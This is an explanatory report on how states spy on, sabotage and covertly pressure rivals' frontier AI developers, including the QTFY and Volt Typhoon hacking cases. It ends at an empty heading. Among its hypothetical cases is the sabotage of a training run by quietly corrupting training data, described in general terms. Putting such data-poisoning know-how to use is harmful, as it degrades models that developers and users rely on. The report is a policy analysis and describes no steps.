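# Covert leverage, deniability and counterintelligence in state competition over frontier AI

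## Frontier AI, intelligence services and the terms used

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work that produces them. A few companies in the United States and a larger number in China compete to build such models, and both governments treat the outcome as a matter of national power. When governments care this much about a technology, their intelligence services usually want to know how a rival's version works, how far along it is, whether they can copy it and sometimes whether they can sabotage it. They prefer to act without leaving proof of who gave the order.

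For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and specialists which problems in AI security matter most. The top priority was a government policy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets. Some of the authors work for companies that sell AI security, as the paper discloses. The ranking reflects the respondents' concerns, but there is much less public evidence of actual theft.

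American developers still lead in late 2026, but the size of the lead depends on how it is measured. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three American leaders against dozens of strong Chinese developers, of which DeepSeek is the best known. The research group Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The gap looks tiny in test scores. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called it "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model 2.7% ahead in March (Business Today, 2026), and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3% in October. Both kinds of figure can be right, because gaining a few points on a test may take half a year of work. The trend is also unclear.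 In September, *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) quoted the China specialist Samm Sacks, who called the gap "narrow and fragile". In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) raised the prospect of a lag of up to nine months, with export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on another's outputs) among the causes. Epoch AI puts the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer seeing the use, about four months behind the best closed models since January 2026. On these estimates, stealing a leading closed model would give the thief a head start of only months.

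### What a rival might take or damage

Model weights are the numbers that a model learned in training. They are stored in files, and anyone who copies the files can run the model on suitable hardware without doing any research of their own. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, therefore describes stolen weights as an immediate, usable capability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a closed model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and a stolen copy might run without any of the developer's safeguards. The report found no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025, but the owner may never notice a theft because copying a file leaves the original in place.

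Training methods, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights, are a very different sort of target. They are the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power a language model needed for a fixed level of performance roughly every eight months. An insight rarely exists in only one place. The same training recipe may be in code, in an internal document and in its inventors' heads, so a rival can hack into a computer system, steal the document or get someone to talk. Some of the most valuable ideas are also very small. Participants in RAND's workshop thought an idea like the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

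Stealing methods also gives a thief something different from stealing weights. Suppose a rival had learned how to train models on human ratings of their answers before researchers published the technique. The rival would have had no new model to run, but could have improved every model it trained afterwards. A stolen method is of little use to a thief without the computing power, data and engineers to apply it, although the thief could sell it to someone who has all three. Stolen weights can also reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

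Research plans become outdated fastest, but they matter because they show which approaches a leading developer is backing and, perhaps more usefully, which ones it tried and dropped. A rival that learns about a dead end saves the months it would have spent finding it.

Chips and data centres are physical, so no one can copy them over a network. A spy can steal a chip's design files, but very few companies have a factory that can turn them into chips. A state that wants advanced chips therefore mostly has to buy them, through middlemen if export controls forbid the sale. A data centre stays in one place, but a rival can break into its networks or damage its building, cooling or electricity supply. Karl Mueller, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Sarah Kreps, Miles Brundage and others, lists targets a state might attack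 to hold back a rival's AI, including labs, chip foundries, data centres, power systems, the models themselves, and people from researchers to investors.

Skilled people are a difficult case because a service can recruit them as spies or threaten them, but a competitor can also offer them a job, which is usually legal and transfers much of the same know-how. They also create an insider threat, the risk that someone with legitimate access takes, leaks or damages what they can reach.

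### The services

The US intelligence community is a federation of 18 organisations (DeVine, 2022, *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community*). Three matter most here. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) recruits human sources abroad and has historically run most covert action. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications, breaks into foreign networks and helps protect the government's own sensitive systems. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) hunts foreign spies inside the United States, and because its agents can make arrests, its work most often ends up in court.

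China's Ministry of State Security (MSS) handles both foreign intelligence and domestic counterintelligence, roughly the CIA's job and a good part of the FBI's. It works through provincial and city bureaus as well as from Beijing. The People's Liberation Army has its own intelligence staff and, since a reorganisation in 2024, a Cyberspace Force for network operations.

Other states have comparable bodies. Russia has the SVR for foreign intelligence, the GRU for military intelligence and the FSB for internal security. In Britain, MI6 runs agents abroad, GCHQ intercepts communications and MI5 counters spies at home. Israel has Mossad and Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit. North Korea's Reconnaissance General Bureau combines spying with hacking for money. A service's role is not evidence that it carried out any particular operation.

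### What the terms mean

*Espionage* means secretly collecting information that its holder wants to protect. A *clandestine operation* is one whose existence the sponsor wants to hide. *Covert action* means trying to change conditions abroad while hiding, or at least never acknowledging, the sponsor's role, even if everyone can see the effects. *Sabotage* means deliberately degrading a rival's systems or work, often from within. *Counterintelligence* means detecting, blocking, misleading or exploiting foreign intelligence operations.

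People often confuse "clandestine" and "covert". As DeVine explains, "clandestine" refers to hiding the activity and "covert" to hiding who is behind it. An operation can be both.

*Deniability* is a sponsor's ability to reject responsibility without anyone conclusively refuting it. *Attribution* is the judgement of who carried out an operation and who directed it, and investigators can often establish the first long before the second. A *false flag* is evidence that the culprit plants or imitates to shift the blame to someone else. A *proxy* is a contractor, company, criminal group or individual acting for a state at a distance. *Covert leverage* is the ability to influence a rival's choices through hidden access, control or threat, and a state can have it before it has damaged anything.

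Of these terms, covert action has the most elaborate legal definition, at least in the United States. In June 1948 the National Security Council, the president's forum for foreign and military policy, issued directive NSC 10/2, which gave the CIA the job of running covert operations against hostile states and in support of friendly ones. According to the State Department's *Note on U.S. Covert Actions*, planners had to make sure that American responsibility was "not evident to unauthorized persons" and that, if an operation came to light, the government could "plausibly disclaim any responsibility". The council counted propaganda, economic warfare, sabotage, demolition and help for underground resistance movements as covert operations. It excluded espionage, counter-espionage, open combat by regular forces, and deception in support of military operations.

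No statute required a president to tell Congress about any of this until 1974. The present definition dates from 1991 and stands in Title 50, section 3093 of the U.S. Code, *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*. It covers activity by the US government "to influence political, economic, or military conditions abroad" where the government intends that its role "will not be apparent or acknowledged publicly". Congress excluded four groups of activities:

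- those whose primary purpose is to acquire intelligence, plus traditional counterintelligence, traditional work on the security of government programmes, and administration;
- traditional diplomatic or military activities, and routine support for them;
- traditional law enforcement by US law enforcement agencies, and routine support for it;
- routine support for the overt work of other US agencies abroad.

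Any action within the definition needs a "finding", a written decision by the president that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency, the president may decide first and put the finding in writing within 48 hours. The finding must name the agencies that will take a significant part and specify whether the plan involves any third party outside the government and its contractors, so the law covers at least some kinds of proxy. The president must normally report the finding to the congressional intelligence committees before the operation begins.

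American law excludes traditional military activities from its definition of covert action. In a law for fiscal year 2019, Congress put clandestine military operations in cyberspace under that exclusion, provided that they meet certain conditions on who authorises them and what they are for. The law's negotiators, quoted by DeVine, complained that uncertainty about the rules had left the Pentagon proposing only actions that it could carry out "overtly on attributable infrastructure without deniability". A secret military hack that the government never intends to acknowledge can now fall outside the legal definition of "covert action", so an official who denies that a covert action took place may be telling the truth in a narrow sense. The House intelligence committee had raised a related problem in 2009, when it objected that the Pentagon so often labelled secret intelligence-gathering as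 preparation for military operations that the distinction had become "all but meaningless".

The statute also covers only US government activity, so it does not help classify a Chinese or Russian operation. The older description by the Senate committee that Frank Church chaired in the mid-1970s works better for that because it can apply to any state. In *Covert Action as a Vehicle for Foreign Policy Implementation*, the committee described activity "meant to further the sponsoring nation's foreign policy objectives" and concealed well enough that the nation can plausibly deny responsibility.

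### Four invented cases

Suppose an officer of a foreign intelligence service breaks into a developer's servers and copies the weights of an unreleased model. This is espionage, and it is clandestine because the plan depends on nobody noticing. If an American agency did this abroad, the operation would fall outside the statutory definition of covert action as long as its primary purpose was to acquire intelligence. Weights are not a perfect fit for that phrase, because the thief gets a working product as well as information. If the service then posts the weights online anonymously to wreck the developer's business, the posting is covert action, because it is an attempt to change economic conditions abroad while hiding the sponsor's role.

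Suppose someone posing as a consultant bribes an engineer at an AI company. The term for this depends on what the bribe is for. Paying for notes on a training method is espionage through a recruited insider, while paying the engineer to slip a bug into the code is sabotage. If the engineer goes to the FBI and starts handing over false notes under its direction, the defenders are doing counterintelligence.

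An intruder could sabotage a training run by altering a small part of the training data so that the model comes out worse and the staff blame their own methods. This is clandestine because no one is supposed to know that anything happened. It is also covert action in the ordinary sense, because it aims to weaken a rival while hiding the sponsor. In American law, whether it counts as covert action would depend on who did it. The CIA would need a presidential finding, but a military cyber unit might do the same thing without one if the operation met the conditions of the 2019 law.

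*A planted news story.* A service secretly pays a website to publish a false report that a rival's best-known model sends customers' data abroad, and a large customer cancels its contract. Anyone can read the story, so only the payment is clandestine. Propaganda is one of the oldest kinds of covert action and was on the NSC 10/2 list. This is not sabotage, because the developer's systems work as well as before, even if the lost contract does more harm than a ruined training run would have. Section 3093 forbids the US government from planting such a story as a covert action aimed at American media or public opinion. If a Chinese or Russian service planted it in an American outlet, the operation would fit the Church committee's description.

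## Why states hide their role in an operation, and why victims often stay silent

A state that sponsors an operation can hide that anything happened, who carried it out, or who ordered it. It can lose one of these secrets and keep the others. If a spy copies a model's weights and nobody notices, all three stay secret. If the developer later finds the copying in its logs, it may still not know who did it. If investigators trace the theft to a small contractor abroad, the government that hired the contractor can still claim it knew nothing.

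### Plausible and implausible deniability

The planners behind NSC 10/2 wanted deniability to be plausible, so that an outsider who looked at the evidence would have good reason to doubt the sponsor's involvement. The intelligence scholars Rory Cormac and Richard Aldrich argued in *Grey is the new black* (2018) that many covert operations never met this standard. Informed people knew who was responsible, sometimes while the operation was still under way, and the sponsor carried on anyway. Cormac and Aldrich call this *implausible deniability*. Few people believe the denial, but it is still useful because the sponsor never acknowledges its role.

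In 2014, for example, Russia seized Crimea using soldiers with modern Russian equipment and no insignia. President Vladimir Putin called them local self-defence forces, then admitted in April, after the annexation, that Russian troops had taken part. Few foreign governments believed his first account, but it gave those that wanted to avoid a confrontation a reason to wait.

A sponsor may even want one audience to recognize its role. Before Chile's 1964 election, J. C. King, a CIA division chief, recommended funding Eduardo Frei's campaign in a way that would let Frei infer the money was American while still "permitting plausible denial". Presumably King wanted Frei to be grateful to the United States.

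It is hard to tell how much a denial achieves when nobody believes it. Western governments imposed sanctions over Crimea despite Russia's denials, and might have done no more if Putin had admitted Russia's role immediately. Officials also sometimes improvise an implausible denial after an operation they meant to keep secret is exposed.

### Reasons to hide

The most obvious reason for a state to hide its role is to avoid retaliation. A government cannot punish an attacker it has not identified, and if it knows who attacked but cannot show its evidence, it will struggle to win allies' support. However, governments do not need courtroom proof to impose sanctions or expel diplomats, and they can retaliate in secret without convincing anyone. Hiding also makes it harder for a state to make demands, because the victim cannot give in to an unknown party.

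States also hide operations to keep a conflict from growing, and this can work even when the rival knows about them. The political scientist Austin Carson argues this in *Secret Wars* (2018). During the Korean War, Soviet pilots flew jets with Chinese or North Korean markings against American aircraft, under orders to avoid areas where a crash might expose them. Americans monitoring the radio heard them speaking Russian. The US government kept quiet because publicity could have led to demands for a wider war with the Soviet Union. Soviet and American pilots fought each other for more than two years without either government admitting it.

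Carson argues that secrecy limits a conflict because it spares the rival's leaders pressure from their own public and allies to retaliate, and because it shows the rival that the sponsor wants to keep the conflict from escalating. The rival may then help keep the secret, even if the two sides never agreed to.

Secrecy can also make a crisis worse. When the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, Washington claimed to have lost a weather aircraft. Nikita Khrushchev then revealed that the Soviets had the pilot alive. President Eisenhower had to admit to the flights, and a summit in Paris collapsed within days. A rival's reason for keeping quiet is also hard to prove, since what looks like an effort to contain a conflict might only have been an effort to protect its radio intercepts. Carson could use internal documents from the 1950s to tell these motives apart, but nobody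 outside government has such documents for the current AI rivalry.

Michael Poznansky's *In the Shadow of International Law* (2020) argues that leaders who want to overthrow a foreign government act openly when they have a legal justification and covertly when they have none. The United Nations Charter of 1945 restricts the use of force to a few situations, such as self-defence. In Poznansky's view, openly violating those limits would make leaders look like hypocrites and cast doubt on their other commitments. The United States hid its part in the 1961 exile invasion of Cuba, but in 1965 it openly sent troops into the Dominican Republic, saying it had to protect American citizens there.

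Carson's theory predicts secrecy when there is a danger of a larger war, and Poznansky's predicts it when a government has no lawful excuse. American efforts against Salvador Allende's government in Chile in the early 1970s fit Poznansky's theory better, because they carried little risk of war with the Soviet Union but had no legal justification. But his theory does not explain why Washington stayed silent about the Soviet pilots, since exposing them would not have revealed any American violation. Its main weakness as a guide to espionage is that international law has no general ban on peacetime spying, so a service that steals secrets must usually have some other reason to hide.

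One reason states hide their role is to protect sources. A recruited engineer or a hole in a network can produce information for years, but only if the victim does not know about it. This explains why a service hides an operation while it is running, but it explains less well why a government keeps denying the operation after the engineer has been arrested or the hole closed. Officials can also cite source protection when they mainly want to avoid embarrassment, and outsiders have no way to check.

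Leaders may also have a domestic motive, which is to hide an unpopular operation from voters, legislators or courts. The Church committee concluded in 1975 that plausible denial, which was meant to protect the country, had been "expanded to mask decisions of the president and his senior staff members". In the 1980s President Reagan's national security adviser, John Poindexter, deliberately did not ask the president about diverting money from Iranian arms sales to rebels in Nicaragua, so that Reagan could later deny knowing about it. A leader who is kept uninformed in this way loses control over what subordinates do. Domestic politics also does not fully explain why states hide their role, because governments with little to fear from voters or legislators are at least as secretive as democracies.

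### What a victim gains and loses by silence

A victim that has found an intruder can often learn more by watching it than by exposing it. The victim can find out what the intruder is looking for, feed it false material and trace its other targets, all of which become harder after a public accusation. Silence also keeps the victim's detection methods secret, spares it public embarrassment and leaves its leaders free not to respond.

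When a victim stays silent, the sponsor faces no public consequences and other targets get no warning. The intruder also knows that the victim is hiding the break-in, and may be able to use that as leverage. If the story comes out later, the victim has to explain both the break-in and the silence.

Many victims disclose an intrusion without publicly blaming anyone. For example, Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an intrusion into government agencies in the summer of 2026 but did not name a culprit (Lee, 2026, *Dark models*). An accused government can stay silent too. Beijing accuses the NSA of attacking China's National Time Service Center, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (Feng, 2026, *China rejects US cyber smear*). Lin Jian, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, complained that Washington had never responded. American silence is not evidence that the accusation is true,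 since governments commonly refuse to comment on both true and false claims of this kind.

### Proxies and grades of state involvement

A state can hide its role by working through a proxy, such as a company or a criminal group. Investigators who identify the hackers must then show how the proxy is connected to the government. The government also gets skills it may not have in-house, but it gives up some control. Contractors take other clients, keep careless records and may attack targets the government would have left alone.

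The label "state-sponsored" is therefore too vague to show how far a government was involved. Jason Healey, in *Beyond Attribution* (2012), distinguished ten degrees of national responsibility for cyberattacks. Four of these degrees are enough to describe most public cases.

| Grade | What officials do | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance | Leave hackers alone as long as they avoid certain targets | A long record of attacks abroad without arrests |
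| Awareness | Know about a particular operation and let it continue | Reports or messages to officials before or during it |
| Support | Provide money, tools or protection, or buy what the hackers steal | Payments, contracts, shared systems |
| Command | Choose the target or order the intrusion | Instructions, or a contract that names the target |

International law sets a high bar for holding a state responsible for what its proxies do, and even extensive support may not meet it. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. But the court did not treat the rebels' abuses as American acts, because it lacked proof that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which they happened.

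### The QTFY case

The Justice Department (2026) announced on 26 August that it and the FBI had seized, with a court's permission, the internet domains behind two hacking platforms, QScan and QTRouter. It attributed both platforms to QTFY, a group of hackers who worked for a private company, Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology.

*China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory from the FBI, the NSA and the US military's Cyber National Mission Force, describes how the platforms worked. QScan assigned tasks to a pool of machines, mostly rented servers outside China, which searched the internet for weaknesses and tried to exploit them. It had more than 200 attack programs and completed over two million tasks on one day in 2024. QTFY also used it to break into poorly protected internet-connected devices, such as home routers and cameras,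 and added them to QTRouter, a relay network. A hacker could then send traffic through a chain of these devices, so the victim saw a connection from an ordinary address, perhaps in its own country.

QTRouter hid the identities of attackers, and it had more than one user. Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the telecoms company Lumen, helped the FBI with the case and calls the operation a "quartermaster" because it supplied shared equipment to other hackers. According to *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools* (Greig, 2026), the FBI's affidavit named the MSS and the People's Liberation Army as the main users, and the FBI said that QTFY also had unspecified customers outside the government. Tracing an intrusion to QTRouter therefore identifies the network's supplier but not necessarily its user.

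The advisory's partial timeline of targets runs from a failed attempt on the Department of Energy in May 2018 to a failed attempt on a US election system in June 2026. In May 2024 the group took data from more than 300 organisations, including defence contractors, banks and universities. That September it used previously unknown flaws in an Ivanti software product against three Energy Department laboratories and the National Institutes of Health. Kapko (2026), in *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies*, reported that the hackers got into their networks.

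American officials at first overstated the damage. Their announcement listed NASA, the Federal Reserve, the Senate and four other agencies as "victims". *US officials revise claims that government agencies were hacked by Chinese* (Vicens and Satter, 2026), published by Reuters, reports that the department changed this to "targets" two days later. According to The News International's *US revises Chinese hack claims after China hits back over ‘state-sponsored’ charges* (2026), the affidavit had alleged from the start that the hackers targeted all the agencies but compromised only some. The Senate was one of the agencies they failed to compromise.

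Kapko reported that the FBI had been investigating the group since at least 2019, before the hackers took data from those 300 organisations. We can't know whether an earlier public warning would have protected any of them. The long investigation did produce a detailed picture of the network, and the authorities could shut down both platforms by seizing the domains written into the software.

The evidence about state direction is strongest on support. The advisory lists business relationships between the company and two MSS units as of June 2026. One of the units had earlier signed two contracts with i-Soon, another Chinese hacking company. QTFY's members included former soldiers, who used their connections to win contracts "related to the targeting of critical infrastructure". The advisory also cites labels that users' software sent when connecting as a sign that Chinese government staff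 in four places used QTRouter themselves. If this is right, any intrusion those officials carried out was a direct act of the state.

Government command of the intrusions is harder to establish. Contracts for attacking critical infrastructure suggest that somebody in government chose the kind of target, or at least paid for it. But the advisory's history of the company and timeline of targets do not identify an official who ordered a particular intrusion, and neither do Greig's and Kapko's accounts of the affidavit. QTFY's members also bought and sold attack tools and access to victims' networks on a freelance market, which suggests some independent business. Kapko calls the company a "front company", which suggests that it existed to hide the government's role, but the advisory's term, "enabling company", better fits a firm with other customers.

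Nearly all of this evidence comes from the American government or from Lumen, which worked with it. A judge can approve a seizure without hearing the other side and on probable cause, a far lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. Beijing rejects the accusation, and Lin said the American statement "lacks evidence".

In the i-Soon case, American prosecutors made a stronger claim, that the state had commanded the hacking. In March 2025 the Justice Department announced charges against 12 Chinese nationals, including two officers of the Ministry of Public Security, China's police ministry, and alleged that the hackers had broken into computers "at the direction of" that ministry and the MSS. But Security Affairs also described hackers in the case who broke into systems for profit and sold the data to the government or to third parties, which is closer to support. One company can evidently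 work under both arrangements. The defendants were still at large when the Justice Department announced the charges, so no court had tested the allegations.

Uren (2026), in *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting*, counts QTFY's system as the third Chinese espionage network of its kind that the United States has disrupted since December 2023. The US government also traced an earlier one, Raptor Train, to a Chinese technology company. These networks are very useful to Chinese intelligence services, and Uren expects the contractors to rebuild. A sister network of the one disrupted in 2023 has since more than doubled in size.

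### Which reasons hold for AI

QTFY's known targets do not include an AI company, but the group tried and failed to break into an American semiconductor company in February 2024. Lumen told The Hacker News that the hackers were particularly interested in academic research (*FBI Disrupts China-Linked QTFY Infrastructure Used to Steal Data From U.S. Organizations*, 2026). An intelligence service that wanted AI research could use the same suppliers.

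Protecting sources is probably the best reason to hide an operation against an AI developer. A stolen model or research plan soon goes out of date, so a source who keeps reporting may be worth more than any single theft. Fear of escalation matters less for theft, because nobody is likely to start a war over copied files. Washington and Beijing also show little sign of keeping each other's secrets in the way Carson describes, since American agencies openly accused six Chinese companies of distillation in September 2026. Sabotage of a data centre or a large training run would be more dangerous, so both governments might prefer to keep quiet about it.

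The legal motive for secrecy is stronger for AI than for most espionage. In September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. A government that wanted to give a stolen training method to its own companies would therefore have to hide its role or admit to breaking the agreement. The word "knowingly" also gives both governments a reason to use contractors and ask them few questions. Domestic politics probably adds little, though a government that presents its AI industry as a national achievement would not want to admit that a leading model depended on stolen work.

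A company whose technology is stolen can sue or complain, but only its government can impose sanctions. If the company keeps the theft secret, the sponsoring state may escape punishment even if it hid its role badly.

Companies may keep quiet about a theft because disclosing it can frighten customers and investors, invite lawsuits and draw attention to poor security. A company that does business in the thief's country may also not want to offend that country's government. When Google announced in January 2010 that hackers in China had stolen some of its intellectual property, it said that at least 20 other large companies had also been targeted, but few of them came forward. Since late 2023, companies listed on American stock exchanges have had to disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. However, each company makes that judgement itself,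 and the rule does not cover unlisted firms.

OpenAI faced this choice in 2023. Cade Metz reported in the New York Times in July 2024 that a hacker had got into the company's internal messaging system and taken details of its technology from a staff discussion forum. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Executives told employees and the board but not the public or the FBI, partly because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. They may have been right, but a freelancer who sells to an intelligence service can look just like a private individual, and a company would struggle to tell the difference without a government's help.

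Company silence also makes the public record hard to interpret. No theft of a leading model's weights has been confirmed, which could mean that none has happened or that a victim noticed one and told nobody.

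## How hidden access can put pressure on a rival

A state that uses hidden access to steal from a rival only needs the theft to go unnoticed. Using that access to make the rival change course, for example by lifting an export control or cancelling an arms sale, is harder because the state has to let the rival know who is making the demand and how to satisfy it, without giving up its deniability.

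The economist Thomas Schelling set out the standard account of coercion in *Arms and Influence* (1966). Coercion depends on damage that has not yet been done, which the victim can still avoid by giving in. Schelling called a threat that keeps a rival from acting "deterrence" and a threat that makes it act "compellence". Compellence is usually harder, since the coercer must ask for a particular action by a particular time, and the victim has to back down where others can see it. Both also require an assurance that complying will prevent the damage, because a victim that expects the damage either way gains nothing by complying. On this account, an anonymous attack makes a poor threat. If a foreign government secretly switches off a data centre's cooling for an hour, the owner will treat it as a fault and call an engineer, without knowing that anyone is making a demand.

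### A simple model

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a state has hidden access to the electricity supply of a rival's data centres and wants the rival to lift its export controls on chips. The rival complies when

a × s × D > C

where

- a is the rival's belief, from 0 to 1, that this state is responsible for the pressure;
- s is the chance that complying will end the pressure;
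- D is the damage the rival expects if it refuses;
- C is the cost of complying.

A rival has reason to give in only if the damage it expects to avoid is greater than what it gives up. It avoids that damage only if it appeases the right state and that state then stops. Let a be the chance that it has identified the right state, s the chance that this state stops once appeased, D the damage and C the loss from giving in. The rival gives in when a × s × D > C. For example, if s is 0.8, D is 100 and C is 30, a must exceed 0.375. A government that puts a at 30% expects to avoid damage of 24 by giving up 30, so it refuses. At 50% it expects to avoid 40, so it gives in.

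A target can have good reason to comply with a covert threat long before it has proof of who sent it. Other governments usually want stronger evidence before they act. Suppose the target's allies will join in sanctions only if they are at least 80% sure who is responsible. If everyone puts the chance at 60%, and that is enough for the target to comply, the sender gets its concession and avoids the sanctions. The sender therefore wants the target to know who is responsible but nobody else to be able to prove it.

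Deniability also weakens the threat, because a state that denies having access can't openly promise to stop using it, and the target can't easily check that the access has ended. Both problems lower s. If s falls to 0.4, a must exceed 0.75 for the target to gain by complying. If s falls to 0.3, the target gains nothing by complying, even if it is certain who is responsible. The target may also find the access and close it, which reduces D. The model leaves out the risk that giving in invites further demands, and the possibility that the target retaliates.

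### Who knows and who can prove it

There is some historical evidence that governments understand each other's covert signals. Carson and Yarhi-Milo (2017), in *Covert Communication*, used declassified documents to study secret Soviet and American aid in the wars in Angola and Afghanistan. Rivals and local allies noticed the aid and drew conclusions about how determined the sponsor was. They had reason to take the aid seriously because the sponsor had spent resources it could not recover and had risked escalation and political trouble at home.

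Lindsey O'Rourke, a political scientist, found this mostly persuasive. But in her review, *Article Review 76* (2017), she pointed out that open intervention requires more resources and carries more risk on all these counts, so choosing the covert option could equally suggest weak commitment. She had counted 66 covert American attempts at regime change during the Cold War and six overt ones. In many of the covert cases, such as Guatemala in 1954, leaders thought the stakes too low to justify an invasion. O'Rourke also asked how a target can tell that an operation is meant as a message. That objection is stronger for hidden access to computers than for arms shipments, which turn up on a battlefield and need continued funding. Dormant access takes few resources to maintain, and a target that finds it has to guess whether the intruder wanted to spy, prepare for war or bargain.

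Even if the target gets the message, it is not obvious why others should remain in doubt. The target may be withholding intelligence to protect a source. But close allies sometimes disagree even when one is trying hard to convince the others. In 2019 the United States blamed Iran for attacks on oil tankers in the Gulf of Oman, while Japan and Germany said the evidence was insufficient. Pischedda, Cheon and Moller (2024), in *Can you have it both ways?*, think anger explains part of the difference. They showed 402 American adults a report of a fictional terrorist attack with hundreds of casualties, which intelligence agencies had linked to an invented group. Some participants read that the attack had struck their own country, and others that it had struck a foreign one. When the group had not claimed the attack, 51% of those who read about an attack on their own country blamed the group with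 at least some confidence, compared with 34% of those who read about a foreign one. Anger accounted for about a quarter of the gap. When the group had claimed responsibility, there was no significant gap.

This test involved ordinary people reading about a massacre, and officials who find a dormant intruder in a water company's network are unlikely to be as angry. If the effect does carry over, it could hurt a coercer as well as help, since an angry target may confidently blame a state that did nothing and retaliate against it.

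A state can also tell the target what it has done. In *Attribution and Secrecy in Cyberspace* (2016), an article on the national security website War on the Rocks, Michael Poznansky and Evan Perkoski argue that hackers have to hide while they prepare an operation but can choose afterwards whether to admit it. Spies have no reason to admit it, but a state that wants to coerce does, because showing what it has done makes its threats of future attacks more believable. Admitting it privately impresses only the target, while a public admission impresses everyone, but privacy lets the target's leaders give in without their own public knowing. Secret coercion is hard to study because a policy change made under secret pressure looks just like one made by choice. In UConn Today's *Claiming Credit for Cyberattacks*, Perkoski guessed that it might take another 30 or 40 years to learn what states are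 doing with their cyber operations.

Unlike most coercers, a blackmailer with stolen material can stay anonymous, as Poznansky and Perkoski note. In 2014 hackers calling themselves the Guardians of Peace broke into Sony Pictures and demanded that it withhold *The Interview*, a comedy about killing the North Korean leader. The American government blamed North Korea, which denied it. Sony cancelled the film's wide release, then showed it in some cinemas and online. The files already leaked proved to Sony that the hackers could leak more, whoever they were. Someone who had copied an AI developer's unreleased model could make the same kind of threat, as could an intelligence service with compromising material on an executive. Such threats are weaker because the blackmailer cannot prove to the victim that every copy has been deleted.

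### Volt Typhoon and the Geneva meeting

The best-known case of access held in reserve involves Volt Typhoon, Microsoft's name for a hacking group that the American government attributes to the Chinese state. According to Bamber and Shelley (2026), in *Major Cyber Incident*, the group began breaking into infrastructure organisations on Guam and the US mainland in mid-2021. Microsoft exposed it in May 2023, the same day that the United States and its closest intelligence partners issued a joint advisory. The company judged with medium confidence that the hackers were building the ability to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. In February 2024 American agencies said that the group had kept access to some networks for at least five years. They inferred its purpose partly from its choice of targets, such as water utilities, which hold little information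 useful for espionage.

Volt Typhoon's campaign continued after it was exposed and the FBI disrupted one of the group's relay networks in December 2023. In late October 2026, *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported new research on a three-year operation against government, defence and infrastructure networks. DiMolfetta's sources said it had also affected Energy Department facilities and utilities. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reported that the hackers connected through Silent Train, a quickly changing set of hijacked devices, and got into hundreds of infrastructure networks. AI data centres also need electricity, water and communications, so a state with this kind of access could threaten a data centre without touching the developer's own systems.

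In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that Chinese officials had acknowledged the intrusions at a secret meeting in Geneva in December 2024. CPO Magazine reported that the speaker was Wang Lei, a senior cyber official in China's foreign ministry, and that Nate Fick, the State Department's ambassador for cyberspace, led the American side. Schneier (2025), in *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*, quotes the Journal's key passage, in which a former US official called the remarks "indirect and somewhat ambiguous". Most of the American delegation still took them as a tacit admission and a warning about American support for Taiwan.

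Beijing denies all of it. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on U.S. Media's Distorted and False Report* (2025), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the Journal's account "complete disinformation" and accused the United States of attacking China's infrastructure. In October 2024, two months before Geneva, the ministry publicly endorsed reports that Volt Typhoon was an international ransomware group and that American agencies were framing China.

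If the Journal's sources are right, the episode fits the model well in one respect. Washington was already convinced that China was responsible, so Wang did not need to persuade it. His remarks added the demand that the intrusions had lacked by connecting them to Taiwan, while Beijing went on denying them in public. But the demand for less support for Taiwan was vague. It included no particular action or date, and nothing in the published accounts suggests an offer to withdraw the hackers in return. Someone on the American side also disclosed the private exchange within four months.

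There is no public evidence that Volt Typhoon's access produced a concession. In 2025 the Trump administration held back more than $400 million in military aid to Taiwan, a decision the Washington Post connected to trade talks with Beijing. Fear of Volt Typhoon may have contributed to that decision, but nobody has shown that it did. That December the administration approved arms sales to Taiwan worth about $11 billion, which suggests it was not making concessions.

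Winning concessions in peacetime may not be the main purpose of hidden access. *The Cyber Gap*, a September 2026 Council on Foreign Relations report by Ferren, Segal and Doshi, argues that China wants both leverage in peacetime and the ability to cause havoc in a war. Access meant for a war could succeed completely even if Washington conceded nothing beforehand. If it made an American president more cautious in a crisis over Taiwan, outsiders would see only the caution, not the reason for it. The report also finds that American efforts at deterrence have not changed China's behaviour, so neither side's threats have had many visible results so far.

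### Crypto AG

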